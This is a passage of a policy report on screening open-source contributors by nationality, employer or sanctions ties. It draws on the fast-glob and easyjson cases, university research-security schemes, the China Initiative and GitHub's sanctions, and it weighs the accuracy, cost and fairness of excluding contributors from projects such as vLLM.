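Hunted Labs, another security company, has drawn attention to two packages whose developers work for Russian companies. One of them, easyjson, helps programs exchange data in a common format called JSON. Red Cell Partners, an investor in Hunted Labs, says in its article *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code* that thousands of projects depend on easyjson. A forum post, *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can’t Live Without*, quotes Hunted Labs' finding that developers in Moscow who work for the internet group VK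 appear to control the package completely. Russian state-owned entities control VK, and one of VK's leaders is under American and European sanctions. Having a sanctioned executive doesn't by itself bring a company under OFAC's sanctions.

The other package, fast-glob, helps programs search for files. Its only maintainer works for the Russian technology company Yandex and lives near Moscow. Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* reports that users download it about 70 million times a week and that at least 30 of the Pentagon's pre-built software packages include it. Senator Cotton cited fast-glob in his letter.

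Hunted Labs reported no malicious code in either package, and its co-founder Hayden Smith told Nextgov/FCW that the fast-glob maintainer appeared innocuous. The company hadn't spoken to the maintainer before publishing, according to a Register report that Slashdot quotes. The maintainer told Nextgov/FCW afterwards that he had started the project before joining Yandex and that it had never been part of his job there. "Nobody has ever asked me to manipulate fast-glob," he wrote. He also pointed out that anyone can inspect the code and that it has no networking functions, according to *Department of Defense is Relying on Russian-Maintained Node.js Tool* in Today's General Counsel.

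The maintainer's reply can't rule out future pressure. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, told Nextgov/FCW that the maintainer might be "totally fine" but was subject to laws beyond his control. Barnes is a president at Red Cell, so he has an interest in Hunted Labs' success, but his point about coercion is sound. A malicious update could add the networking functions that the current version lacks.

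The more immediate problem is that only one person maintains fast-glob, which Smith called "extremely risky" regardless of geography. A lone maintainer in any country could fall ill, lose interest or have an account stolen. Replacing him with a lone maintainer in the United States would reduce the risk of Russian coercion but not the other risks. A second maintainer who had to approve each release would help with both coercion and the reliance on one person.

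Anchore, another software security company, observes that Hunted Labs could find these connections because neither project had hidden them. A search for openly Russian maintainers would have missed Jia Tan. When Anchore looked up the owners of several widely used JavaScript projects, only React, which belongs to Meta, listed a real location.

### How often would a flag be right?

Suppose 1,000 people contribute to a project and one of them is hostile. A screening tool has a 50 percent chance of flagging that person, but it also flags 21 percent of the other 999, or about 210 people. A flagged person therefore has about a 0.24 percent chance of being hostile (0.5 divided by 210.3, the expected number of people flagged).

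These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many contributors are hostile or how many of them Strider's tool would flag. The 21 percent comes from openvino-genai, on the assumption that everyone Strider flagged there was innocent.

Now suppose that hostile contributors use false identities with no suspicious connections, so the tool has only a 10 percent chance of catching one. It still flags as many innocent people, because they have no reason to hide where they studied. The table gives the results for both cases and for a much more selective tool.

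| Chance of flagging the hostile person | Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 21 percent | About 210 | 0.24 percent |
| 10 percent | 21 percent | About 210 | 0.05 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 percent | About 20 | 2.4 percent |

A randomly chosen contributor has a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile. In the first case, a flagged contributor is 2.4 times as likely to be hostile, so the flag provides a little information. In the second, a flagged contributor is less likely to be hostile than the average contributor, so a project that concentrated on flagged people would be watching the wrong ones. A flag misleads whenever it marks a smaller share of hostile contributors than of innocent ones.

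Strider could argue that a score is only a reason to look more closely, which is fair if a closer look takes little work. A defence contractor could perhaps review the work of 210 people, but most volunteer projects couldn't. The selective tool in the last row gives a reviewer only about 20 innocent people to check, and its flags are ten times as likely to be right.

The calculation doesn't apply in the same way to sanctions checks, which depend on whether someone works for a listed company. A correct match has legal consequences even if the person is harmless.

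### Looking at behaviour and code first

A tool can be more selective if it uses what people do in a project. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, tested this on XZ and 19 other open-source projects, in which 1,996 people had written pull requests. Nealon looked for newcomers who had merged their own changes without anyone else's review. Only 40 people had ever merged unreviewed changes of their own. Nealon kept those who had done so within two years of their first contribution, then excluded people who had joined more than four years ago and a few records with inconsistent dates. This left four people, including Jia Tan.

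The other three were innocent. One had become a project's main maintainer after meeting the previous maintainer in person, and another had contributed to a project for years before it moved to GitHub. The third apparently worked for the same company as the maintainer of the project they contributed to. Someone who knew the projects could have cleared all three quickly, without asking about their citizenship.

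One correct flag in four is about a hundred times better than 0.24 percent, but the method would probably do worse on an unknown case, because Nealon knew who the attacker was and adjusted the filters after seeing the results. An attacker could also avoid it by using a second false account to approve the changes. Still, Jia Tan first merged an unreviewed change in December 2022, 14 months before the backdoor, so even an imperfect warning could have given Collin time to act.

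Sherman and Bibaud argue more broadly for examining contributions before contributors' countries. Their employer, Margin Research, has worked on SocialCyber, a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that studies threats to open-source communities. Margin Research's *Russia's Open-Source Code and Private-Sector Cybersecurity Ecosystem* (2022) lists the threats the project covers, including flawed code, misleading bug reports and information campaigns aimed at developers. None of these requires the attacker to live in a particular country.

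Sherman and Bibaud's main argument is that agencies have limited staff. One survey they cite found open-source components in more than 96 percent of over 1,000 commercial codebases, so an agency can't investigate or replace everything with a foreign contributor. If it treats all Chinese code as a threat, it spends most of its time on harmless changes and has less left for the dangerous ones. They would rather have agencies use automated tools and human analysts to separate ordinary bug fixes from quietly inserted flaws.

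They do consider geography. Their example begins with a project that has many contributors in Russia, and they treat inconsistent time zones as a warning sign. But they use location to decide where to look, then judge from the code whether something is wrong.

They also recommend measuring how developers work, such as how often they switch between tasks or rewrite one another's code, because these patterns can show where vulnerabilities are likely. Such measurements won't reliably distinguish sabotage from carelessness, but a maintainer who finds a missing length check can fix it without knowing which caused it.

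## What has screening researchers by country achieved in universities?

Universities and research funders screen people for foreign ties on a far larger scale than any open-source project, and some of the results are public. The checks have uncovered scores of undisclosed jobs and grants, mostly Chinese. They have also frightened many researchers who were accused of nothing. No government seems to have measured how much harm the checks prevented.

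Universities call this work research security. It aims to stop foreign governments from stealing research or secretly influencing the people who do it.

### How the main schemes work

In the United States, a presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, strengthened the rules on what applicants for federal research money must disclose. They have to list their foreign posts and any support they receive, foreign or domestic. Six funders now use common disclosure forms, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). American and Chinese professors fill in the same form, so this duty isn't any of the four kinds of rule. It excludes nobody by itself, but it gives funders the information they need to apply an employer rule.

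One such rule concerns talent programmes, which pay scientists to work in another country, often part-time. Many countries run them, and most are harmless. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 makes researchers on federal grants, including Americans, certify that they don't belong to a "malign" programme. Broadly, that means one linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea whose contract requires members, for example, to hand over intellectual property without permission or keep the arrangement secret.

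Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), Canada's main federal funders have, since May 2024, refused grants that would advance a sensitive technology, such as some kinds of AI, if anyone on the project is currently affiliated with a listed organisation. The list, the Government of Canada's *Named Research Organizations* (2024), includes Chinese military universities and civilian bodies such as Moscow's Kharkevich Institute for Information Transmission Problems. A Russian citizen employed only by the University of Toronto can take part in a funded project, but a Canadian with a second post at the Kharkevich Institute can't. The policy defines an affiliation as being employed, holding an appointment or conducting research at an organisation, whereas NeurIPS left the word undefined.

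Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires foreign researchers and postgraduates to get clearance before they work on subjects with possible uses in advanced weapons, unless their nationality is exempt. Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* (2022) lists the exempt nationalities, which include those of the European Union, the United States, Japan and South Korea. The government calls the scheme "country-agnostic" in an answer to Parliament reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament. That description is hard to reconcile with the exemptions, because citizenship decides who has to apply, though officials then consider each applicant's own history.

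| Scheme | Who has to answer | What can lead to refusal | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disclosure under NSPM-33 | Leading researchers on federal grants | A false or incomplete answer | None of the four |
| US ban on malign talent programmes | Leading researchers on federal grants | A contract with such a programme | Employer |
| Canada's affiliation policy | Researchers on grants that advance a sensitive technology | A current tie to a named organisation | List-based |
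| Britain's ATAS | Foreign researchers and postgraduates in sensitive subjects, unless exempt | Officials' view of the person's background | Nationality, then an individual check |

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched its China Initiative in November 2018 to coordinate cases of trade-secret theft, hacking and spying. The department justified the focus on China by pointing out that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state (WorldECR, 2022).

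The department never published a full list of the initiative's cases. The best independent count is the database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao compiled for MIT Technology Review in December 2021, which covers 77 cases and 148 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Another 23 concerned research integrity, usually a failure to disclose a foreign post or grant. The defendants included 130 people of Chinese heritage (88 percent). Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, but many others were in China and had never stood trial.

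The cases against academics often failed. In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting researchers accused of hiding Chinese military ties on visa forms. That September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee. The government dismissed its case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, admitting that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. The best-known person convicted was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent programme. Lieber is an American with no Chinese background, so a check on citizenship or ancestry would have missed him.

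The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. Olsen (2022), who ran its national security division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. He maintained that real security concerns had motivated the department, but accepted that grouping cases under one country's name had helped create a "harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He said that his division would from then on examine the evidence of intent and the connection to national security before prosecuting an academic, and that people who corrected their own past omissions would be less likely to face charges.

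The 88 percent figure doesn't prove bias, because a programme aimed at China will probably find many Chinese defendants, and China's agencies may prefer to recruit people of Chinese heritage. The outcomes of cases are better evidence. MIT Technology Review reports that Andrew Kim, a lawyer, studied economic espionage cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that prosecutors brought charges under the act against people of Chinese heritage more often than against others, but won convictions against them much less often. Prosecutors may have charged them on weaker evidence, but the conviction rate could also be lower because some defendants stayed abroad.

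Kim also found that just under half of all defendants were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China, far below the department's figure of 80 percent. The two figures may measure different things, since the act covers both spying for a foreign government and ordinary commercial theft. The share of defendants who were of Chinese descent had already risen before the initiative. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an earlier study that classified defendants by name, found that it was 17 percent from 1997 to 2009 and 52 percent afterwards.

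### What the checks found

In a separate campaign, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began writing to universities in 2018 about grant holders it suspected of hiding foreign ties. By June 2020 it had examined 189 scientists and reported that 133 had failed to disclose a foreign grant and 102 had failed to disclose their part in a talent programme. By 2023 the total had reached 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) found fewer cases. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) describes three in which the NSF suspended or ended grants because someone had hidden a foreign affiliation.

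These findings matter even if nobody stole anything, because a funder that doesn't know about a scientist's second laboratory in China can't tell whether it is paying for work that someone else has already funded. Hiding a grant isn't itself espionage, though, and a scientist who lost a job didn't necessarily leak any secrets.

The clearest successes against spying came from ordinary investigations. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine technology by inviting an American company's engineer to give a talk in China. The FBI caught him by following up that invitation. Olsen mentions four recent espionage prosecutions as examples of China's attempts to recruit US citizens with links to the intelligence agencies, and a rule against Chinese citizens would not have excluded those people.

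Canada and Britain publish some figures on refusals. The Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* reports that 1,140 applications for research with outside partners came under its security guidelines in the year to March 2024. Funders sent 24 of them to security officials and refused four because the risks could not be reduced enough. In the previous 21 months, they had refused 32 of 1,739. These guidelines predate the affiliation policy and are mainly used to vet companies that want to work with universities. The government promised the affiliation policy's first results for late 2025, but they were still missing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's index of reports in July 2026.

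British refusals rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020, 951 in 2021 and 1,104 in 2022, according to Technology Times' *Scientists students entry to UK refused amid China crackdown* (2023). Officials turned down roughly one in 45 of the about 50,000 applications in 2022. Some of the increase reflects the scheme's expansion in 2021 to cover researchers as well as postgraduates. These figures don't show whether officials refused the right people. To find out, a government would have to follow up both those it refused and those it admitted, and neither country appears to have published such a study.

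### Effects on researchers who had done nothing wrong

The best evidence of side effects comes from the NIH investigations. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines the publications of more than 113,000 scientists between 2010 and 2021. It compares American scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially after accounting for each publication's impact. The gap was wider in fields that relied more on NIH money and collaborated more with China.

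That pattern suggests the investigations were a cause, because a general decline in international research would have affected both groups. The pandemic is harder to rule out, because it began less than two years after the first letters and China's borders stayed closed longer than most countries' did.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 people of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. About 72 percent didn't feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, and the survey had no comparison group of other scientists. Some of the fear may also have come from anti-Asian violence during the pandemic. Still, when established scientists stop applying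 for grants, the funders that the investigations were meant to protect lose out.

The NIH investigations enforced a disclosure duty that applied to everyone, but they mainly frightened one group. A rule that doesn't mention nationality can work much like a nationality rule if officials enforce it mostly against people with ties to one country.

Britain's scheme also causes delays. In a January 2026 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2026), the MP Wendy Chamberlain described waits of up to six months. About a tenth of the students at the University of St Andrews who needed clearance had their start dates affected. A Syrian academic there missed his father's funeral while waiting for permission to travel, and was then told that leaving the country would mean starting his visa and security applications again.

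Six days later, a minister said in a written answer, also on Parallel Parliament, that 98 percent of the past year's applications took 30 working days or less. Both accounts could be accurate, because if applications are still near 50,000 a year, the remaining 2 percent is about 1,000 people.

### Is disclosure enough?

In 2019 the NSF asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether some areas of basic research needed tighter control. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) advises against tighter control, partly because fields have no clear boundaries. AI, for example, is used in biology, physics and engineering, so it would be hard to define what a rule covered. Another reason is that American research depends on foreigners. Between 1995 and 2015 the number of international full-time graduate students in computer science in the United States rose from 7,883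 to 45,970, while the number of Americans rose only from 8,627 to 12,539.

JASON calls disclosure "our main defense" against foreign influence. If a foreign sponsor's contract forbids a professor to mention it, the sponsor can later threaten to reveal the contract to the professor's university. The threat loses most of its force once the university knows. JASON therefore wants institutions to treat concealment as seriously as faked data, with penalties that can include dismissal. It also wants them to judge Chinese scientists by their own actions, not their government's.

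Exclusion can undermine this defence by giving people a reason to lie. Several JASON members had heard that student networks were advising applicants not to mention AI or hypersonics on visa forms.

Disclosure also depends on honesty, and JASON's own evidence shows the problem. It cites a search of co-authored papers that found 188 scholars in the United States with ties to foreign military institutions. A scientist secretly helping the security services under China's intelligence law would be very unlikely to declare it. JASON says the scale of the problem is "poorly defined", so it can't show that disclosure would catch most cases.

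Some critics want much stricter screening. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank, found hundreds of scientists at British universities working on sensitive subjects who had ties to military-linked Chinese universities. It argues that the United States would have barred them from almost all postgraduate study. Since 2020, American visa policy has combined a nationality rule with an employer rule by excluding many Chinese graduate students with past or present links to organisations that support China's military.

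The think tank doesn't accuse these scientists of theft or other wrongdoing. Its finding shows that British officials accept a risk that American officials don't, but it doesn't show that the risk led to harm. The argument is strongest for weapons-related research that isn't public, where a single leak could be serious and can't be undone.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

American policy now relies more on lists of institutions. In its latest list, the Pentagon names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran that it considers likely to misuse American-funded research. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 barred the Pentagon from funding universities that do basic research with listed institutions, and the 2026 act extended the restriction. Congress left the SAFE Research Act, a House proposal, out of the 2026 act. The proposal would have restricted federal funding more broadly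 for scientists who collaborate with institutions in adversary countries.

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon also barred research projects it funds from collaborating with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, which includes Huawei. This could directly affect open-source AI, because a Pentagon-funded laboratory that contributes to PyTorch works on the same code as Huawei's engineers. It is unclear whether reviewing a public patch from Huawei would count as collaboration. The same memo calls for automated tools to vet and monitor researchers.

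Disclosure rules have expanded more slowly. Guidelines from the White House science office (OSTP, 2024) will require universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money to certify that they run a security programme. According to AAU, agencies had not yet put this requirement into effect in February 2026. JD Supra's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline* warns that a university could face claims for defrauding the government if its certification is wrong.

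European governments are also tightening their rules. In April 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law to screen people who want to do research on sensitive technologies. Since 2023, the EU's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has excluded organisations based in China from its projects closest to the market, and its plans for 2026 and 2027 widen the exclusion. The restriction depends on where an organisation is based, so a Chinese citizen at a German university can still take part.

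### How far the comparison with open source holds

A university knows far more about its staff than an open-source project knows about its contributors. It has seen their passports, pays their salaries and can dismiss them. Funders can demand their money back and ban a researcher who lies. A contributor who lies to a project risks little more than losing an account, and can open another.

Open-source projects would find the British scheme especially hard to copy. Applicants must provide their previous studies and jobs, all their published papers, two referees and details of their funding, according to the University of Huddersfield's *Applicant guidance*. Government officials then assess the answers. Few volunteers would go through that to fix a bug, and few maintainers could judge the answers. Canada's rule is simpler, but University of Calgary staff still had to review 622 applications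 in the first year, according to the university's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*.

Universities and open-source projects also face different dangers. Research security mostly tries to keep knowledge from leaking, whereas an open-source project publishes its knowledge and has to guard against harmful code. A hidden Chinese grant might matter a great deal to a university with unpublished results, but it reveals little about whether someone's patch contains a backdoor. The record of universities is therefore weak evidence on whether screening would prevent sabotage, but better evidence on how honest people react to being screened.

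Canada's rules for large scientific collaborations are the closest parallel to vetting in a software project. These collaborations can have thousands of members, many of whom never meet. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* accepts that a Canadian researcher can't know every member's affiliations, and allows papers to list members from named organisations as co-authors if they weren't directly involved in the funded work. Only the people who do that work have to comply. An AI project could similarly question only the few people who can approve changes or publish releases, rather than everyone who opens a pull request.

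Canada also counts only current ties, partly out of fairness to people who can't change their past. Strider's top scores for the two openvino-genai reviewers were based on old jobs and degrees, which a project following Canada's approach would ignore. It would instead ask maintainers whom they work for now, which is easy to answer honestly.

Projects could also easily adopt Olsen's leniency towards people who correct their own omissions. If a project publicly expels a maintainer for reporting a move to a sanctioned company a month late, the others will learn to keep quiet. A project also needs to ask all its maintainers the same question. If it asks only those with Chinese names, it will repeat the mistake that made a neutral American disclosure rule feel like an accusation.

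## What do exclusions cost a project, and are they fair?

When a project excludes people, it loses their work and perhaps the work of others who expect to be excluded next. Researchers have rarely measured either loss in open-source software. The most direct study is about GitHub, which restricted developers in several sanctioned territories in July 2019 and restored full access for developers in Iran in January 2021.

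### Did Iranian developers come back to GitHub?

OFAC's licence for Iran covers free and paid accounts, public and private repositories, and individuals and organisations, according to GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021). People in Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk are still limited to using public repositories for personal, non-commercial purposes, and people in North Korea can't use the site at all. GitHub infers locations from evidence such as internet addresses and payment history, so travellers can lose access while in a restricted region and regain it after leaving. Users whom GitHub flags by mistake can appeal, but restricted users generally can't download or delete their own private code.

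*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) draws on the profiles of 156,493 users in four sanctioned places and four others. It looks more closely at 5,743 users who listed Iran as their location and had joined by the end of 2019. Of these, 3,748 contributed both during and after the restrictions, while 1,947, or 34 percent, stopped. Almost 96 percent of those who stopped returned after GitHub lifted the restrictions.

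The return rate is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had removed everyone who made no contributions in 2022. An Iranian developer who gave up on GitHub in 2019 and never came back isn't in the sample. For comparison, *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 18 projects in which developers who had abandoned a project had only a 35 to 55 percent chance of returning. In the same study, 45 percent of core developers stopped contributing for at least a year, so some of the Iranians might have stopped anyway.

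Fan and colleagues say the people who carried on found ways around the sanctions. Many probably didn't need to, because GitHub had left public repositories open. Iranian activity grew in 2020, though by less than in any of the four comparison places. It had also grown by less in 2018, before the restrictions, so the restrictions may not be the reason for the difference.

The study shows that thousands of Iranian developers kept working while GitHub restricted private and paid services. It can't show how many left permanently, or what would have happened if public projects had also excluded them.

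Location-based restrictions also affect opponents of the government under sanctions. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) describes the harm to activists and dissidents as particularly serious because internet security is vital to them.

### What a project loses when someone leaves

A project can lose a contributor's past work as well as their future work. In 2022 GitHub suspended the accounts of some Russian developers without warning the projects they had worked on. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) reports that the developers' pull requests, bug reports and comments disappeared until GitHub restored them. The merged code would have stayed in place, but without the discussions that explained it.

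The loss is most serious when few people understand the code. Nourry and colleagues examined 36,464 projects with at least ten contributors. About 90 percent had at some point lost all their core developers, the few people without whom a project may stall. Only 27 percent of those projects attracted a new core developer. Popular projects seem to do better. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a study of 1,932 popular projects, in which core developers abandoned 315 and new ones revived 128 of those, or 41 percent.

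Most of these developers presumably left by choice, so the figures don't measure exclusion. A project might survive an exclusion more easily than a voluntary departure if the maintainer is willing to train a successor, but sanctions could make it harder by stopping an American successor from asking the old maintainer how the code works.

Exclusions may also slow bug fixes. Nourry and colleagues cite a study of 174 projects that found projects with higher turnover took longer to fix bugs, although a slow project may also drive people away. A project can also lose a maintainer who settles arguments and trains newcomers, work that commit counts don't measure. *Invisible Labor* (2025), an interview study of why long-term contributors leave, cites research showing that communication and team-building skills strongly predict who leads a project.

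Hardware support is especially likely to end up unmaintained because maintainers usually need the device to test it. Since kernel developers began deleting the code for Russia's Baikal processors, owners have had to stay on Linux 6.18 or earlier, according to It's FOSS. The manufacturer's commercial troubles also contributed to this.

AI tools have similar weak points. In llama.cpp, the component for Huawei's chips accounts for less than 2 percent of merged changes, but Lee and colleagues found that it makes up 6.3 percent of downloads labelled for particular hardware, more than the versions for AMD or Intel. Counting changes alone would therefore underestimate how many users would notice if its maintainers had to leave.

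### What would vLLM lose without its contributors in China?

Ant Open Source estimates that a third of vLLM's contributors are in China, though their share of the work may be larger or smaller. vLLM's release 0.27.0 contained 561 commits from 242 people, 64 of them new to the project. If a third of the 242 lived in China, a ban on contributors there would have excluded about 80 people. Depending on what they had contributed, the release might have lost a few small fixes or its support for an important new model.

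vLLM's *Committers* lists 46 active committers and the areas they look after. Some areas have only one owner, including security, collaboration with Alibaba's Qwen team, and LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. Losing one of those owners could hurt more than losing 50 people who had each fixed one bug. The list gives no locations, and names are no guide to where people live, so outsiders can't work out how many committers a ban would remove.

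Excluding committers would leave more review work for those who remain. Luu reports 1,918 commits for June 2026, or about 42 for each of the 46 committers. If a ban removed ten committers and the pace stayed the same, the other 36 would have about 53 each. Hurried reviewers miss more, so a ban meant to improve security could make it easier to slip in a backdoor.

Other losses might be smaller than they appear. Support for Huawei's Ascend and Baidu's Kunlun chips is less exposed because vLLM connects to them through plug-ins. Smith's *Project Update* lists these plug-ins among vLLM's related projects. Excluding an AI company's staff wouldn't necessarily end support for its models either. Lee and colleagues found that model developers did only 6.7 percent of the work to support their own models in llama.cpp, while the core team and people with no known employer did almost two-thirds.

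The excluded developers could take their skills to a competing project. Ant Open Source counted 194 people who have contributed code to both vLLM and SGLang, about 30 percent of SGLang's code contributors. One Alibaba Cloud engineer submitted 18 pull requests to vLLM, then switched to SGLang and submitted 52.

A demanding identity check might also deter people whom the project would have accepted. Nourry and colleagues cite research on 9,977 projects showing that developers were less likely to contribute to projects with strict contribution guidelines. Those guidelines were presumably about code, so questions about citizenship could have a different effect.

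### Separate copies and national platforms

People who lose their place in a project can still use its code. Open-source licences let anyone start a fork, a separate copy developed independently. As the two versions diverge, developers have to write or adapt each fix for both, and users of one version may wait for a security fix that users of the other already have.

China already has some of the infrastructure for a split. In 2020 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology backed Gitee, a domestic equivalent of GitHub. According to Interconnected, a newsletter by a former GitHub employee, every notable Chinese project set up a copy there to comply. The copies took extra work to maintain, and most activity stayed on GitHub.

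Losing access to foreign technology had a stronger effect on Huawei. After the US put it on the Entity List in May 2019, the company published a server operating system, an AI framework called MindSpore and a mobile operating system called OpenHarmony. By October 2024 it had removed all Android code from its phone software. Huawei had begun some of this work years earlier as a backup plan, so the listing accelerated a split that was already under way. The company also kept contributing to Linux, which still accepted its engineers' work, and was the largest contributor to the version released in December 2022.

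*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that Chinese developers forked language-model repositories more often around major American policy events, including chip controls. Their average rose by 0.143 forks per repository per week, compared with 0.012 for American developers. This isn't good evidence of a split, because GitHub users routinely fork a repository just to propose a change to it. The chip controls also didn't restrict who could contribute.

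Russia's digital ministry responded to the kernel removals by proposing an alternative Linux community with countries willing to work with Russia. Some Chinese volunteers, by contrast, want closer ties with the rest of the world. Chen and Jiang write in *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era* that their group, Kaiyuanshe, aims to connect open-source communities in the East and West.

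International collaboration shows little sign of shrinking overall so far. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) reports that contributions to public projects in other economies rose 16 percent from the previous quarter. But AI agents may account for some of that growth, and collaboration between two particular countries could have declined even as the total rose. The same update shows strong growth in Syria since late 2025, when GitHub widened access there after the US relaxed its sanctions.

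Opinion surveys also suggest that people want to keep working together. *The State of Sovereign AI* (Gerosa, Hermansen and colleagues, 2025), a Linux Foundation survey of 233 people, found that 79 percent valued developing AI with less reliance on outsiders, but 94 percent considered global collaboration essential to doing so. Geopolitical tension was an obstacle for 28 percent overall and 36 percent in the Asia-Pacific region. The foundation has an interest in promoting collaboration, and people who had already withdrawn from international projects were probably less likely to take part in the survey.

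### Do open-source principles forbid exclusion?

Under the Open Source Definition, the standard the Open Source Initiative uses to judge licences, a licence "must not discriminate against any person or group of persons". This protects everyone's right to use, change and share the code, but it doesn't oblige a project to accept anyone's patch or make anyone a maintainer. The explanation accompanying the clause supports a broader principle, however, that the widest range of people should be equally eligible to contribute.

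The Contributor Covenant, a code of conduct that the Linux kernel and many other projects have adopted, promises a harassment-free experience regardless of nationality. Politely removing a sanctioned company's employee isn't harassment, but a rule excluding all Russians would be hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise.

GitHub believes that "all developers should be free to use GitHub, no matter where they are". It has a commercial interest in a large international community, but that doesn't make the principle wrong. Brock (2025) argues in *Open Source Is Not Local Source, and the Case for Global Cooperation* that global collaboration benefits everyone, and warns of a chilling effect from the dispute over Russia.

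Some reasons for refusing to make someone a maintainer are unacceptable, even though nobody has a right to the position. An employer doesn't owe any particular applicant a job, but it still shouldn't reject one for being Chinese. Projects can still be selective. vLLM calls committer status "highly selective", and any project needs to be able to remove people who approve bad code. But removing a maintainer needs a better reason than declining to appoint one, because it takes away something they earned, often through years of unpaid work.

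### Is it fair to judge someone by a group's average?

Suppose contributors from one country are ten times as likely to be hostile as everyone else. If the usual rate is one in 100,000, theirs is one in 10,000. A project that excluded 10,000 of them would, on average, exclude 9,999 people who had done nothing wrong.

Judging people by group averages isn't always unfair. Insurers charge young drivers more, including the careful ones. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that decisions about individuals can't avoid generalisations. Even a project that trusts a contributor because of their long record is relying on how others with similar records have behaved.

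But some generalisations take more account of the person than others. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argued in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that treating people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to the choices they have made. On this view, a maintainer's ten years of careful reviews should count for a lot, but a rule based only on nationality ignores them.

People may also misjudge how much risk a group poses. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues showed American policymakers research proposals that were identical except for the partners' location. When the partners were in Germany, 68 percent gave unconditional support, compared with 28 percent when they were in China. Among scientists, the gap was 18 percentage points. The experiments can't establish how large a gap the real risks would justify,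 but a maintainer who relies on instinct may penalise Chinese contributors heavily without checking whether the risk warrants it.

Excluding contributors because they work for a sanctioned company is easier to defend than excluding them because of their nationality. Nationality is a particularly poor basis for blame because people don't choose where they are born, and many can't easily change their citizenship. Working for a sanctioned company is usually a choice, the company can give its employees orders, and employees can end the restriction by leaving the company.

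Some people, however, have no realistic alternative to their current job. An engineer who designs processors in Russia may find that every suitable employer is under sanctions. Someone on a work visa tied to one company may have to leave the country if they resign. It would be unfair to exclude these people as a punishment. Excluding them as a precaution is more defensible, because they are as exposed to pressure from their employers as anyone else, but the exclusion should end when they leave the job.

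The same reasoning would support a nationality rule only if citizenship itself gave a government that much power, but where people and their families live usually matters more.

### Could the danger to users outweigh the unfairness?

Millions of people may depend on software that a few dozen people maintain. Even a small chance of a backdoor could therefore matter more than unfairness to a few contributors. To test this argument, a project could estimate how much damage each exclusion would prevent on average:

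*chance that the person is hostile × chance that they would get a backdoor into a release × chance that the rule would prevent the attack × damage to users*

Suppose the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile and, as an ordinary contributor, a 1 percent chance of getting a backdoor past reviewers. Suppose also that the rule has only a 10 percent chance of preventing the attack, because a hostile contributor could lie about their nationality or steal someone else's account. If a backdoor would cause $1 billion of damage, excluding this person prevents $100 of damage on average. If the person is a committer with a 50 percent chance of success, it prevents $5,000 on average.

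A good committer's work is probably worth more than $5,000 to the project, even before counting the unfairness of excluding them. But these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If hostile committers were 100 times as common, excluding a committer would prevent $500,000 of damage on average, and the case for exclusion would be much stronger.

Supporters of a nationality rule would need evidence that contributors from the excluded country are hostile more often than others with the same access. They would also need to show that the rule would stop a useful share of attackers and prevent damage that a second reviewer wouldn't. Intelligence agencies may have some of this evidence, but volunteer projects can't examine it, and the people they exclude can't challenge it.

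## How could a project design a vetting policy?

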